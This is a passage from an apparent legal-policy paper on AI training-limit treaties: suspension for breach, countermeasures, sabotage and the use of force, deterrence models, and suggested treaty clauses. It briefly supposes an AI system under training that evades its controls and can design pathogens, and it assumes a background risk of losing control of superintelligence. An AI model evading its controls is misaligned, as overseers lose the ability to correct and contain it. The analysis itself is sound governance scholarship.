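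If states did adopt a binding protocol, parts of it would probably qualify under Article 60(5). The International Committee of the Red Cross wants a ban on autonomous weapons that target people directly and on those whose effects are unpredictable. Suppose A and B accepted such a ban, and B then sent drones that hunted people without human control. If A suspended the ban and did the same, it would endanger civilians in B, much as laying mines along B's roads would. There is a strong case that Article 60(5) would protect A's duty not to use the weapons. It is less clear that it would protect a duty not to build or stockpile them, for the same reasons as with mines.

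A protocol of this kind would only loosely resemble a training limit. It would regulate what a weapon does, while a training limit regulates how much computation goes into an AI system before anyone knows what the system will do. A small model could guide an autonomous weapon, and some autonomous weapons use no AI. Scher and colleagues cite the protocol on blinding lasers as a precedent for their draft but recognise the difference. That protocol forbids states to use or transfer the lasers and does not try to stop anyone from testing one or making one by accident. MIRI's draft goes further because its drafters believe that making a superintelligence even once could be fatal.

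### The Council of Europe convention

Another AI treaty, the Council of Europe's convention on artificial intelligence, looks at first like a more promising model. The Council, an organisation of 46 European states separate from the European Union, opened the convention for signature in September 2024. The Council of Europe (2026) describes it as the first binding international treaty meant to make the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

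The convention is not in force. In October 2026, the Dutch government's treaty database page *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatories, including the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan, but only the European Union had ratified, on 15 May 2026. The convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from member states of the Council of Europe, according to *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business site Portfolio. The European Union is not a member state, so its ratification does not count towards the three.

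Article 60 doesn't apply until the convention enters into force, because states can't suspend a treaty that isn't yet operating. Until then, signatories that intend to ratify have only the lesser duty under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention not to defeat the treaty's object and purpose.

Once in force, the convention would have a good claim to a humanitarian character, at least for anyone who accepts that Article 60(5) covers human rights treaties. Suppose B's police used an AI system that singled out members of an ethnic minority for arrest. Even without Article 60(5), A probably could not suspend the convention alone, for the same reasons as when B tortures its own citizens. Article 60(5) would prevent the other parties from unanimously agreeing to suspend the core safeguards, such as those against discrimination, towards B. Duties to exchange information or submit reports would have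 a weaker claim to this protection.

None of this helps a training limit, because the convention doesn't contain one. It largely exempts research and development on systems not yet available for use, and it excludes national defence. B could train a model with 10^25 FLOP, or 10^27, without violating it. States could add a training limit to the convention as a protocol, which would place the limit in a human rights treaty. But a court would still look at what the limit did and why the parties wanted it, and its place in a human rights treaty would be unlikely to stop states from caring about its effect on the balance of power.

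### The answer for A, B and C

Suppose A, B and C have ratified a treaty much like MIRI's draft but with no special rule on breach. B trains a system with 10^25 FLOP, and A gives notice that it is suspending the training limit with respect to itself.

A would rely on Article 60(2)(c) and argue that B's breach had radically changed every party's position. C could object that Article 60(5) protects the limit, pointing to the preamble's reference to the deaths of all people and arguing that a second illegal run would put C's own population in still greater danger. This objection would be respectable, and strongest if the parties had feared a loss of control more than they feared one another. But A would probably win, because the treaty would resemble arms control in structure, language and much of its purpose, and no court has yet treated an arms control limit as a humanitarian provision.

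If the treaty limited training without stating why, C would have almost no case under Article 60(5). If the treaty also banned the use of AI to attack civilians, that ban would most likely continue to bind A even if the training limit did not.

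## Could a state withhold AI limits as a countermeasure?

Even if A could suspend the training limit under Article 60, it would normally have to give three months' notice. A countermeasure can be faster. Suppose A leaves the treaty in force, trains its own system with 10^25 FLOP, and announces that it will return to the limit once B does. B's breach of the treaty is a wrongful act that A can respond to. Whether A may respond this way depends on Article 50 of the Articles on State Responsibility and on what A owes to C.

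Two parts of Article 50 do little to protect the limit. Training a model is not a use of force, so the ban on force does not cover it. The rule on dispute settlement protects only the treaty's procedure for handling disputes. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, a state accused of a breach must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. A would have to meet those deadlines if B complained about its training run, but the rule would not require A to stop the run.

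### The argument from the right to life

Article 50 also protects fundamental human rights, and the obvious one to invoke is the right to life. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026), a paper on legal rights for AI systems, argues that people already have a right to government protection from catastrophic harm by AI. It cites Article 6 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which protects the right to life.

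The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the Covenant, interprets Article 6 in *General comment No. 36* (2018). It calls the right to life supreme and allows no derogation from it, even in war. In its view, states must protect people from reasonably foreseeable threats, including those from private companies, and can violate the right even if nobody dies.

Two paragraphs deal with weapons. In the first, the Committee requires states that study or develop any new weapon to consider the effect on the right to life. It adds that they should not develop autonomous weapons and put them into operation without first establishing that their use would be lawful. In the second, it considers the threat or use of weapons of mass destruction incompatible with respect for the right to life, and calls on states not to develop, produce or test them. Both paragraphs cover making a weapon as well as using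 it, which is useful to anyone defending a limit on training. The argument would run as follows:

1. A state must protect life from foreseeable threats, including the development of technology that could kill on a catastrophic scale.
2. By ratifying a treaty like MIRI's draft, A accepted that training above 10^24 FLOP is such a threat.
3. Therefore A would violate the right to life by exceeding the limit, and Article 50 forbids it to do so as a countermeasure.

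The argument works even if A owes no human rights duties to people in B or C, because A's run would also endanger people in A.

The main objection to this argument is that if the duty to protect life turned every safety treaty into a human rights obligation, states could hardly ever withhold performance of one. The chair of the UN Human Rights Committee showed similar caution while the Committee was drafting the comment, reminding members that the text was about the right to life, not about weapons of mass destruction, and need not address every possible link between the two.

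The comment's treatment of other treaties also supports the objection. According to CGLJ's *UN Human Rights Committee Clarifies, Expands Guidance on Right to Life*, the Committee thinks the right to life should inform states' obligations under environmental law, but reading an environmental treaty this way does not change what kind of treaty it is. InDepthNews reports that a footnote lists the main treaties on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons as contributing to states' disarmament obligations. An AI treaty might one day belong on that list. But the Committee asks states to act on these weapons "in accordance with their international obligations", which suggests that it was referring to duties states had accepted elsewhere, not giving every clause of those treaties the status of a human right.

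Article 50 may rule out the most dangerous runs above the limit, but the objection succeeds for the rest. The article forbids any countermeasure that would breach a human rights obligation, so the test is whether A's run would violate the right to life if there were no AI treaty. A run of 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP almost certainly would not, since developers have trained larger models without a catastrophe. But if A's own tests showed that the system could design a new pathogen and was evading its controls, A could not easily reconcile continuing the run with its duty to protect life.

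Even this limited argument depends partly on which state A is. The United States has ratified the Covenant. China signed it in 1998 but has never ratified it, so the argument against China would have to rest on customary international law. The Committee's comments aren't binding, although the International Court of Justice said in 2010 that it should give them great weight.

### Humanitarian obligations and peremptory norms

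Article 50(1)(c) protects humanitarian obligations "prohibiting reprisals". On the narrow reading, a training limit qualifies only if its treaty also forbids parties from exceeding the limit as a reprisal, because the limit itself prohibits only training. On the broad reading, the limit would still need a humanitarian character, which is also the weakest point of its claim under Article 60(5).

The ban on reprisals in MIRI's draft does not satisfy Article 50(1)(c), because it protects governments that act against dangerous AI projects, not people who might suffer from retaliation.

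An AI limit does not meet the test for a peremptory norm either. Under Article 53 of the Vienna Convention, the "international community of States as a whole" must accept and recognise the norm as one from which no derogation is permitted. The International Law Commission concluded in 2022 that the norm must first belong to general international law, usually as custom, and that a very large and representative majority of states must then accept it as peremptory. The views of groups other than states can provide context but do not count towards that majority.

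Customary international law does not limit AI training, so such a limit fails at the first step. Public support cannot make up for this. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) records that some 68,000 people signed a statement in late 2025 calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it is safe. They signed as individuals, not on behalf of states.

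Even if every state ratified MIRI's draft, its limit would probably not become peremptory. Any party may withdraw on twelve months' notice if extraordinary events jeopardise its supreme interests, and the If Anyone Builds It version lets a council authorise runs above the limit. States would hardly have agreed to either provision if they believed that no departure from the limit could be allowed.

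*AI Rights with an Off-Switch* also invokes the ban on genocide, which is peremptory. That ban would prohibit A from using an AI system to destroy an ethnic group. It would not normally cover a reckless training run, because genocide requires an intent to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group, and a government that risks everyone's lives does not have that intent.

### Exceeding the limit also wrongs C

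A's promise to C protects the limit much better. If A responded to B's wrongdoing by training a model with 10^25 FLOP, it would also break its promise to C, and B's wrongdoing does not excuse that.

C only has to show that A promised not to exceed 10^24 FLOP and then exceeded it. It does not have to prove that the treaty is humanitarian, that superintelligence is likely or that A's run endangered anyone. This protects a limit even if the treaty's preamble mentions only national security, and it applies equally to runs of 1.1 × 10^24 and 10^27 FLOP. The arms control language that weakens MIRI's draft under Article 60(5) makes no difference here.

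The protection grows with the number of parties. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers a 33-party agreement between China and the members of NATO. If China broke the limit and the United States wanted to exceed it in response, 31 innocent states would have a complaint. The United States could ask them all to consent. This might be easier than it sounds because they would all be its allies, but a single refusal would make it unlawful for the United States to exceed the limit.

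A would also struggle to meet the rule that countermeasures should be reversible as far as possible. It could promise to delete its model once B complied, but B and C could not be sure that no copy remained, and A's engineers would keep what they had learned. In *Countermeasures*, the International Law Commission accepts that some effects cannot be undone. If a state withholds notice of an activity, for example, giving notice afterwards is worthless. But if A could put similar pressure on B through a reversible measure, such as grounding B's airlines, it should do that instead.

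This protection is missing when A and B are the only parties. A first treaty between just the United States and China is quite plausible, since Scher and colleagues expect those two to lead any agreement. State D might face the same danger from A's run, but A would have promised D nothing. States owe the fundamental rules of humanitarian law to the international community as a whole, as Alternatives Humanitaires (2026) points out, but no AI limit has that status. D would therefore have no complaint based on the limit, and B would have to argue that A's response was disproportionate or needlessly irreversible.

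C's protection also weakens as more states exceed the limit. If B exceeds it and A then does the same, both have wronged C and no other innocent party is left. C could then exceed the limit as a countermeasure against both, if it met the other conditions. In a larger treaty this takes more violations, but the last state still complying always ends up in C's position. C's right also does not prevent suspension, because Article 60(2)(c) could release A from its obligations to every party at once.

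### Expelling inspectors

A might keep to the limit and expel the inspectors instead. Under the *If Anyone Builds It* version, most of them would work for an international agency. A would owe the agency a duty to admit them, and B's breach would not excuse A from that duty, just as a neighbour's cheating does not excuse a state from admitting the International Atomic Energy Agency.

The position is less clear in the coalition version, because a coalition's technical body may not be a legal person separate from its members. C could still object, because inspections in A reassure C as well as B. If A excluded the whole team, it would break its promise to C too.

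If the treaty let each party send its own officials into the others' data centres, A could turn away B's officials and continue to admit the agency's and C's, much as the United States did with Russian inspectors in 2011. A could readmit B's officials in a day. But B would then know less about whether A was complying, and might expand its own programme as a precaution. The measure could be lawful, but it could also make B more likely to violate the treaty again.

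### Withholding chips

Neither version of MIRI's draft obliges a party to supply chips. The *If Anyone Builds It* version gives sales between parties a presumption of approval, but this only means that the agency will normally allow them. If A stopped selling chips to B, this would be retorsion, an unfriendly act that needs no legal excuse.

Another treaty might promise deliveries, as Scher and colleagues suggest attracting reluctant states with access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. Suppose A had promised B 10,000 chips a year in return for joining. Withholding them in response to a breach by B would be a countermeasure, and probably a good one, because A could stop B's deliveries without affecting C's and could resume them later. The measure would also be closely related to the breach, which in the Commission's view makes it more likely to be necessary and proportionate.

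A would still have to check who else had a right to the chips. If C had agreed to share B's new data centre and the treaty guaranteed C its share, withholding the chips would also break an obligation to C. Delay would also do lasting harm, because chips delivered two years late are worth much less. The measure would not stop a training run in progress, because B could continue it on the chips it already has.

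Finke describes proposals in which the parties hold keys to each other's AI infrastructure and any of them can halt development by withholding its key. If the treaty let state A withhold its key after a breach by state B, A would break no obligation by doing so. If the treaty instead required A to keep supplying the key, withholding it would be a countermeasure. A could easily reverse it, but it might be disproportionate if the same computers also ran B's hospitals.

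### Sabotage and the line at force

If state A directly interferes with state B's training run, the legality of the interference depends first on whether it amounts to a use of force. A use of force can never be a countermeasure, however serious B's breach.

Buchan (2023), in *Non-forcible measures and the law of self-defence*, treats an act as forcible if it causes or threatens destruction to life and property. For operations against computers, governments disagree about the threshold. Some count only operations that cause physical damage, while others include those that seriously impair how a system functions. Buchan gives the example of a cyber operation that temporarily disrupts military communications. Most commentators would regard it as unlawful intervention but not as force. A could apply the same reasoning to a training run:

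| Effect of A's interference | Is it force? | Could it be a countermeasure? |
|---|---|---|
| B's run stops for a few days and can then continue | Probably not | Possibly, if A meets all the other conditions |
| B loses the unfinished model, but its computers still work | Disputed, though probably not | Doubtful, because the loss may be permanent |
| B's computers stop working for months without physical damage | Disputed | Only if it is not force, and doubtful even then |
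| Chips or buildings are destroyed, or people are hurt | Yes, unless the harm is trivial | No |

The loss of the model is the hardest case. The Commission's commentary says that inflicting irreparable damage could amount to punishment, which is not a lawful aim. A could reply that B had no right to make the model and might have to delete it anyway as reparation. That argument is reasonable if B loses only the model, but much weaker if B also loses lawful work or if a company from C had data on the same computers.

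A would be taking a risk even with a brief interruption. It would have to be right about B's breach, since an honest mistake is no defence, and it would normally have to demand that B stop first, which would warn B.

A might therefore prefer to call its act self-defence, which permits necessary and proportionate force but requires an armed attack. Buchan argues that self-defence also covers non-forcible measures, contrary to the prevailing view and Judge Higgins's 2004 separate opinion at the International Court of Justice, but he still requires an armed attack. Training a model is not an armed attack, even if the model might later help B to carry one out.

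### The draft's "Protective Actions"

MIRI's draft is meant to give states a wider power. Under Article XII, a party may take "Protective Actions" when there is credible evidence that anyone is developing superintelligence in violation of the treaty, or is about to. These can include sabotage, seizing chips and military strikes on AI facilities.

Under the draft, Protective Actions are a last resort and, except in emergencies, come after sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. The acting state must publish its reasons and the conditions under which it will stop. It may not use the action to take territory or change a government. The treaty's executive council reviews each action afterwards.

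This could work between the parties for measures that do not involve force. States may agree on special rules for breaches of their treaty, and B would have accepted in advance that A could interrupt an illegal training run. A would need only credible evidence of a breach, whereas for a countermeasure it would have to prove that the breach had occurred.

A and B cannot, however, simply contract out of the ban on force, because under Article 103 of the UN Charter, Charter obligations prevail over those in any other treaty. Defenders of MIRI's draft could reply that a state may consent to foreign force on its own territory, and that B did so by ratifying. The African Union's founding treaty is a partial precedent. It lets the Union intervene in a member state in cases of war crimes, genocide or crimes against humanity, but only if the members' assembly decides to. MIRI's draft lets one government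 decide alone, perhaps years after B ratified and over B's objection at the time. B's ratification probably does not count as valid consent to force used in that way.

The draft applies Protective Actions to non-parties and to states that have withdrawn, but consent cannot justify these actions against a state that never joined. A and C cannot waive D's right not to be bombed. To bomb D lawfully, A would need authorisation from the Security Council or a genuine case of self-defence.

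The draft invokes the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter and adds that the speed of the threat may require pre-emptive action. Scher and colleagues believe that a single superintelligence anywhere could kill everyone, so defence might be impossible by the time an armed attack occurred. Some governments, including the American and British, accept that a state may act before an imminent attack. They consider how grave the attack would be and whether there will be another chance to stop it.

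This is the drafters' best reply, but it does not fit the danger they fear most, which is that B loses control of its system by accident. In that case B has not attacked anyone, and its training run may be years from producing anything dangerous. The draft makes the problem worse by presuming that any unauthorised development above its limits aims at superintelligence. Under that presumption, a run of 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP could expose a data centre to attack, although the separate requirements of necessity and proportionality should usually prevent this.

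In the commentary, Scher and colleagues cite as precedents the bombing of Iraq in 1998 and the Israeli and American strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. These cases show that states sometimes use force against weapons programmes, but do not establish that the law allows it. When Israel destroyed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981, the Security Council unanimously condemned the attack as a clear violation of the Charter.

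Two of the safeguards are also weaker than they look. The draft requires parties to minimise harm to civilians "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements". The law of war would still apply and is stricter, because it forbids an attack expected to cause excessive civilian harm, whatever the mission requires. In the coalition version, the United States and China would each have a veto on the council that reviews Protective Actions, so the council could not rule against either state without that state's agreement.

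Scher and colleagues answer that states would threaten such action anyway, and that including it in the treaty makes the threat clearer and allows the parties to agree on limits. This is a fair political point. Those limits could legally bind the parties even if the permission to use force were invalid.

### Deterrence by threat of sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, a form of deterrence that does not depend on a treaty. As Hendrycks and Khoja restate it in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), a superpower would threaten to sabotage a rival's AI project before the rival could turn a lead in AI into a decisive advantage. If every major power expected this, none would race ahead. McKay's *Mutual Assured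 AI Malfunction* says the threats include physical attacks on AI infrastructure as well as cyberattacks.

Critics such as Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, doubt that the strategy would work. The strategy also has a legal problem that MIRI's draft avoids. Without a treaty, B breaks no promise by training a large model, so A has no wrongful act to respond to, and even a brief interruption of B's training run could not be a countermeasure.

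Threatening a physical attack would be unlawful in itself, because the Charter bans threatening force as well as using it. The International Court held in 1996 that a threat to use force is unlawful if using that force would be. Defenders could cite nuclear deterrence, which also relies on threats and which the Court did not condemn outright. But a nuclear power usually threatens to respond to an attack, whereas A would be threatening to strike first, at a project that had not harmed it.

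Hendrycks and Khoja could also reply that they are predicting how capable states would behave, not claiming that those states have a legal right to behave that way. But a government that adopted that behavior as policy could still break the law.

A treaty limit would make some of these threats lawful. If B had promised not to use more than 10^24 FLOP in a training run, A could warn that it would respond to a violation by halting chip deliveries or suspending B's landing rights, and perhaps by interrupting the run. A still could not threaten to bomb the data centre.

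## Whether to bar responses in kind, and how a treaty could do it

If state B breaks a treaty like MIRI's draft, existing law will probably let state A suspend the training limit, although A cannot stop observing it as a countermeasure while state C objects. The parties can change this when they write the treaty. They could forbid A to exceed the limit whatever B does, or expressly allow A to exceed it in response to B's breach. They would first have to decide whether they want A to be able to respond in kind, by training above the limit because B has done so.

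### Why states might keep the threat

The usual argument for reciprocity is that B is less likely to cheat if it expects A to resume development in response. To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose that A and B each choose every year whether to respect the limit. If both respect it, each gets a payoff of 3. If only one violates it, the violator gets 5 and the other gets 0. If both violate it, each gets 1.

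In a single year, B does better by violating the limit whatever A does. It gets 5 instead of 3 if A complies, and 1 instead of 0 if A violates. The same is true of A, so both violate and get 1. Repetition can change this. Suppose A announces that it will respect the limit until B violates it and will then resume development permanently. Let *w* be the weight B gives to next year's payoff compared with this year's. Compliance is worth 3 + 3*w* + 3*w*² + ..., or 3/(1 − *w*). Cheating is worth 5 once and 1 in every later year, or 5 + *w*/(1 − *w*). Both come to 6 at *w* = 0.5, so B gains nothing by cheating if *w* is 0.5 or more.

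The calculation assumes that A notices the violation within a year. It also assumes a fairly patient government, but a government facing an election or a war may not be patient.

A right to respond in kind may also make states more willing to join. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) defines a state's security as its own AI capability minus some multiple of its rival's, so a state that pauses alone always becomes less secure. A government that thought this way would be unlikely to ratify a treaty that kept it bound while its rival raced. The formula leaves out the harm from a catastrophe, so it cannot show that racing is wise, but it may describe how some security officials reason. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable. Major powers have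 treated arms limits as conditional before.

### What a second dangerous project adds

Suppose that each project above the limit carries an independent 10 per cent risk of a catastrophe that reduces every state's payoff by L. As before, two such projects create a 19 per cent risk. The table shows each payoff for a single year, minus the expected loss.

| Payoff | L = 0 | L = 5 | L = 15 | L = 25 |
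|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each state, if both respect the limit | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| B, if it violates and A holds back | 5 | 4.5 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| A, if B violates and A holds back | 0 | −0.5 | −1.5 | −2.5 |
| Each state, if B violates and A copies it | 1 | 0.05 | −1.85 | −3.75 |

B gains from an unanswered breach if 5 − 0.1L is more than 3, which means L is below 20. Once B has broken the limit, A gains from breaking it too only if 1 − 0.19L is more than −0.1L, which means L is below about 11.1.

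If L is below 11.1, A has a reason to carry out its threat, and B will be deterred if it expects the reply to come quickly. If L is above 20, B has no reason to cheat. Between 11.1 and 20, B gains by cheating, but A would lose by cheating in reply. At L = 15, for example, B can raise its payoff from 3 to 3.5 by cheating, while A would lower its own from −1.5 to −1.85 by copying B.

In that range something else has to deter B, though it need not be very severe. A penalty has to make B lose more than 2 − 0.1L, which is 0.5 when L is 15 and never more than about 0.9 within the range. If monitors catch only half of all violations, the penalty must be twice as large.

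Making the resumption permanent does not make A's threat easier to believe. If both states raced every year at a 19 per cent annual risk, the chance of avoiding a catastrophe for ten years would be 0.81^10, or about 12 per cent.

A defender of reciprocity could reply that governments do not always act on such calculations, and that B knows this. When L is 15, B gains 0.5 from a breach if A holds back, but loses 4.85 if A resumes out of anger or miscalculation. B is therefore deterred if it thinks A is more than about 9 per cent likely to resume. A legal bar would presumably lower that likelihood, and so weaken deterrence somewhat even where carrying out the threat would be irrational. But if the threat is kept, A might one day carry it out.

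The effect on C is a stronger reason not to leave the decision to A. If A resumes, C bears the same extra risk as A but gets none of the benefit. For A and C together, resuming is worthwhile only if L is below about 5.6. If L is between 5.6 and 11.1, A has a selfish reason to resume even though doing so leaves the innocent states worse off overall.

### What published models add

The illustration assumes that a second project adds almost as much danger as the first. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) instead models two states competing to build superintelligence in a contest that ends as soon as one side wins, so only the winner's precautions matter. Each state can either pause to maximise safety or race, and a racing state that wins has a 15 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe.

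In one version of the model, with two equally capable states, the formulas imply a risk of 12.3 per cent if one state races and 15 per cent if both do. Copying B therefore adds less than three percentage points, compared with nine in the illustration.

This reverses the order of the two thresholds. Roussel and colleagues measure the harm from a catastrophe against the value of winning safely. If the winner takes everything, then once the harm reaches about 1.6 times that value, a state no longer wants to race against a rival that has paused. It still wants to race against a rival that is racing until the harm reaches about 8.9 times that value. Between the two figures, neither state gains by cheating first, but each wants to be free to resume racing if the other cheats. A treaty that barred them from resuming would remove that protection without reducing any temptation to cheat.

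The awkward range from the illustration also appears in their model when one state is well ahead. The leader may prefer to pause even while its rival races, because it is likely to win anyway and fears a catastrophe. The laggard may race because it sees a small chance to overtake the leader. The laggard is then tempted to cheat, and the leader cannot credibly threaten to do the same.

Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that the loser of a real race might still build its own system, which would bring the added risk closer to the figure in the illustration. Their game is also played only once, so it cannot test a threat of permanent resumption.

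*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models that threat more directly. A leader and a follower agree to pause, pay for monitoring, and may restart if they catch the other side cheating. The threat to restart is credible only if the strategic position it would recover is worth more than the extra cost and danger. In the baseline, the recovered position is worth 1.2 and the extra cost and danger come to 0.8, but the baseline values a country's survival at 1 and strategic control at 4. Gan acknowledges that no evidence guides these two values.

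The result depends heavily on Gan's numbers. With the others unchanged, restarting stops being worthwhile once survival is worth more than 3, but cheating remains tempting until survival is worth 8. A government that valued survival and strategic control at 4 each would therefore face a rival with a reason to cheat, and could not credibly threaten to restart.

In the baseline of Gan's model, a cheater who is caught loses 2.2, so a 32 per cent chance of detection is enough to make compliance worthwhile. A treaty that barred restarting would have to replace that threat with another penalty of about the same size, or with better monitoring. If detection were nearly certain, a penalty slightly above 0.7 would be enough.

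Holding back might be less dangerous for a leader than governments fear. In one of Gan's scenarios, the follower cheats from the first day of a 36-month pause, while the leader keeps to the pause until it ends. The follower overtakes the leader's frozen systems, but the leader still reaches the final milestone first, in month 39.6, because its own research is much faster. In another scenario, a leader that pauses alone for twelve months reduces the global risk of catastrophe from 80 to 29 per cent. That figure generously assumes that the first country to finish ends the danger from both. Neither result is reassuring for a leader whose rival can use a temporary advantage to attack it.

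*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a bleaker result. In its model, a larger shared catastrophe widens the range of conditions in which rational actors deploy a system at an expected loss, rather than discouraging them from racing. It considers two remedies, liability for unsafe deployment and sharing the winner's prize. Both change what the first mover gains without requiring a second state to take the same risk.

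Together, the models support removing the right to respond in kind if a second project adds substantial danger and the treaty has other penalties. Barring such responses without other penalties would often be a mistake. In the illustration, it would make cheating worthwhile whenever L is below 20.

### Articles 60(4) and 55 as drafting tools

The parties are legally free to make either choice. Under Article 60(4) of the Vienna Convention, the ordinary rules on suspension for breach are "without prejudice to" any provision in the treaty that applies in the event of a breach. A treaty can therefore widen, narrow or remove the right to suspend.

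Article 55 of the Articles on State Responsibility does the same for countermeasures. The general rules do not apply where, and to the extent that, a special rule governs the consequences of a breach. For example, according to the International Law Commission's commentary, a treaty provision that bars suspending an obligation "under any circumstances" also rules out countermeasures that would withhold its performance.

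Negotiators would be unwise to rely on that phrase alone. Ukraine claimed a right to suspend the Mine Ban Treaty even though its parties had promised never under any circumstances to use mines. A safer clause would name both responses, for example:

> The limit in Article 4 continues to bind each Party even if another Party breaches this Treaty. No Party may suspend or terminate that limit because of such a breach, or withhold performance of it as a countermeasure.

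The reference to breach also weakens any appeal to Article 62, because A can hardly call a breach an unforeseen change of circumstances if the treaty says the limit continues after one. A could not escape the limit by suspending the clause either, since the clause exists to govern what happens after a breach.

This clause would protect the limit whether or not the treaty had a humanitarian character, so it is much more dependable than Article 60(5).

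The treaty should also settle what happens if its enforcement procedure fails. Many lawyers think states may fall back on the general law of countermeasures when a special procedure has clearly broken down. If the parties want the limit to remain binding even then, they should state that in the clause.

### Four possible clauses

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes a useful test of an agreement's stability, namely how much defecting first would increase a state's chance of winning the race. The table applies four clauses to B's illegal run of 10^25 FLOP.

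| Clause | What A may do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Full bar on suspension and countermeasures under the treaty | Keep performing every obligation, including any promised to B | B loses little and keeps its lead |
| Bar on the core limit only | Respect the limit, but stop other performance towards B | The other duties may be worth little to B |
| Suspension only by collective decision | Exceed the limit only if C, or a set majority, agrees | Delay, and vetoes by friends of B |
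| Penalties in trade or chip supply | Cut B off while respecting the limit | B may make its own chips |

A full bar does worst on this test because, if the treaty had promised B chips, A would have to keep delivering them while B used them to break the treaty. A full bar suits the Geneva Conventions, where every duty benefits people who did not commit the breach, but many duties in an AI treaty would benefit B's government directly.

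A bar that covers only the core limit is better. If B broke the treaty, A could still respond without training a dangerous system, by no longer sending B technical data, turning away B's own officials or withholding promised chips. The clause should also protect inspections by an international agency, since they reassure C as well as B.

The treaty could answer the point about C by allowing only a collective decision to lift the limit. It would remove A's right to suspend alone under Article 60(2)(c) and leave the decision to all the innocent parties together, with B excluded from the vote. They could then lift the limit if B's system became so threatening that A's restraint was more dangerous than a second project.

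The best voting rule would depend on the number of parties. In a three-party treaty, C alone could block A. With thirty-three parties, a unanimity rule would let any one of B's allies protect it, so a three-quarters majority might work better. In a treaty between only A and B, excluding B from the vote would leave the decision to A, so the clause would achieve nothing unless an outside body decided instead.

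A collective procedure also takes time. In Gan's model, a follower initially needs twelve months to catch up with a leader that has stopped, but growing computing power reduces this to 8.6 months after a year of pausing and 5.7 months after two. In the main example, the pause is sustainable only while this leaves a state at least 6.9 months to detect cheating and respond. Cooperation therefore lasts until month 18.9, or month 31.8 if monitoring costs half as much.

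If A then needed three months to get permission to restart, it would have three months less to respond. By the end of the first year A would have only 5.6 months left, which is already too little in this example. The exact figures depend on Gan's assumptions, but a voting procedure with no deadline would weaken the threat it was supposed to regulate.

Penalties can work faster because nobody has to build anything. The treaty could require every party to stop chip sales to B within days of a finding that it had exceeded the limit, and to resume them after B had handed over or destroyed the model. Because the treaty would require the cut-off, A would not need to justify it as a countermeasure. The treaty could add trade penalties if B already had enough chips.

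*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* suggests sharing the prize, which would need more caution. B could share profits or medical discoveries, but giving every party a copy of an illegal model would spread the danger the limit was meant to contain.

For parties that mainly fear losing control of AI, the most sensible treaty would bar individual parties from suspending the core limit in response to a breach, penalise breaches swiftly and include a narrow collective power to lift the limit. Parties that mainly fear one another would probably insist on keeping the individual right to suspend, but they could reduce the risk of a hasty response by requiring an independent finding of breach first.

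### What three existing systems would do

The World Trade Organization (WTO) allows a member to retaliate only after it has brought a case against another member for breaking the rules, won it and given the loser a reasonable time to comply. If the loser still does not comply, the winner may ask for authorisation to suspend trade concessions or other obligations at a level equivalent to its loss.

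The retaliation does not have to affect the same kind of trade. In 2009 arbitrators allowed Brazil to respond to American cotton subsidies partly by suspending obligations on services and intellectual property, if Brazil's losses were large enough. Brazil never used this option, because in 2010 the United States agreed to pay about $147 million a year to support Brazilian cotton farming while the two sides worked towards a settlement.

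Under a treaty that followed the WTO model, A could raise tariffs on B's goods once it had won its case. The treaty should not let A suspend the training limit, since an "equivalent" response would then mean another run of 10^25 FLOP. The procedure would also have to be much quicker than the WTO's, because B could finish its run in less than two weeks. WTO cases usually take more than a year, and from December 2019 the Appellate Body lacked enough members to hear appeals, so a losing government could stall a case by appealing. WTO remedies are also aimed mainly at future compliance, but an illegal model remains dangerous after the training stops.

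The European Union goes further and bars its members from responding to a breach of its treaties by breaching them in turn. In a 1979 case about French restrictions on British lamb, the Court of Justice held that a member state may not take corrective measures on its own authority when another fails to meet its obligations. Instead, the European Commission or another member can take the offender to the court, which can impose fines.

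These fines can be effective because the Union also pays its members. In October 2021 the court ordered Poland to pay €1 million a day for disobeying an order about a disciplinary chamber for judges. Poland did not pay, so the Commission deducted the money from European funds owed to Poland.

Under a similar system, A and C would stay within the limit while an agency took B to court. If the agency also distributed chips or access to shared computers, it could deduct B's fines from those benefits. This is probably the strongest protection of the three, but also the least likely to be adopted, because it requires a court that can bind B without B consenting to each case. The United States and China have been reluctant to accept such courts on questions of national security.

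The Chemical Weapons Convention offers a more modest model. If a violation could seriously damage the Convention's purpose, the conference that suspended Syria's vote can also recommend collective measures to the other parties under Article XII. In especially grave cases, the conference must bring the matter to the UN General Assembly and the Security Council.

For A, B and C, this would mean that the conference could take away B's vote and recommend that A and C stop selling it chips, while A and C stayed within the limit. B might not mind losing its vote if it had gained a powerful AI system. The recommendation would not bind A or C, and if B were a permanent member of the Security Council, it could veto any binding measures there. Article XII also does not expressly exclude suspension under the Vienna Convention, so an AI treaty that copied it would still need a separate clause barring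 suspension.

### Remedies and withdrawal in the AI drafts

Article XI of MIRI's draft borrows from the Chemical Weapons Convention but gives its executive council stronger powers. After finding a violation, the council can require more monitoring, make the violator give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend Protective Actions. Taking B's hardware would be the best of these remedies, because it would both punish B and reduce the danger. But in the coalition version, the American and Chinese vetoes would shield those two states from this remedy.

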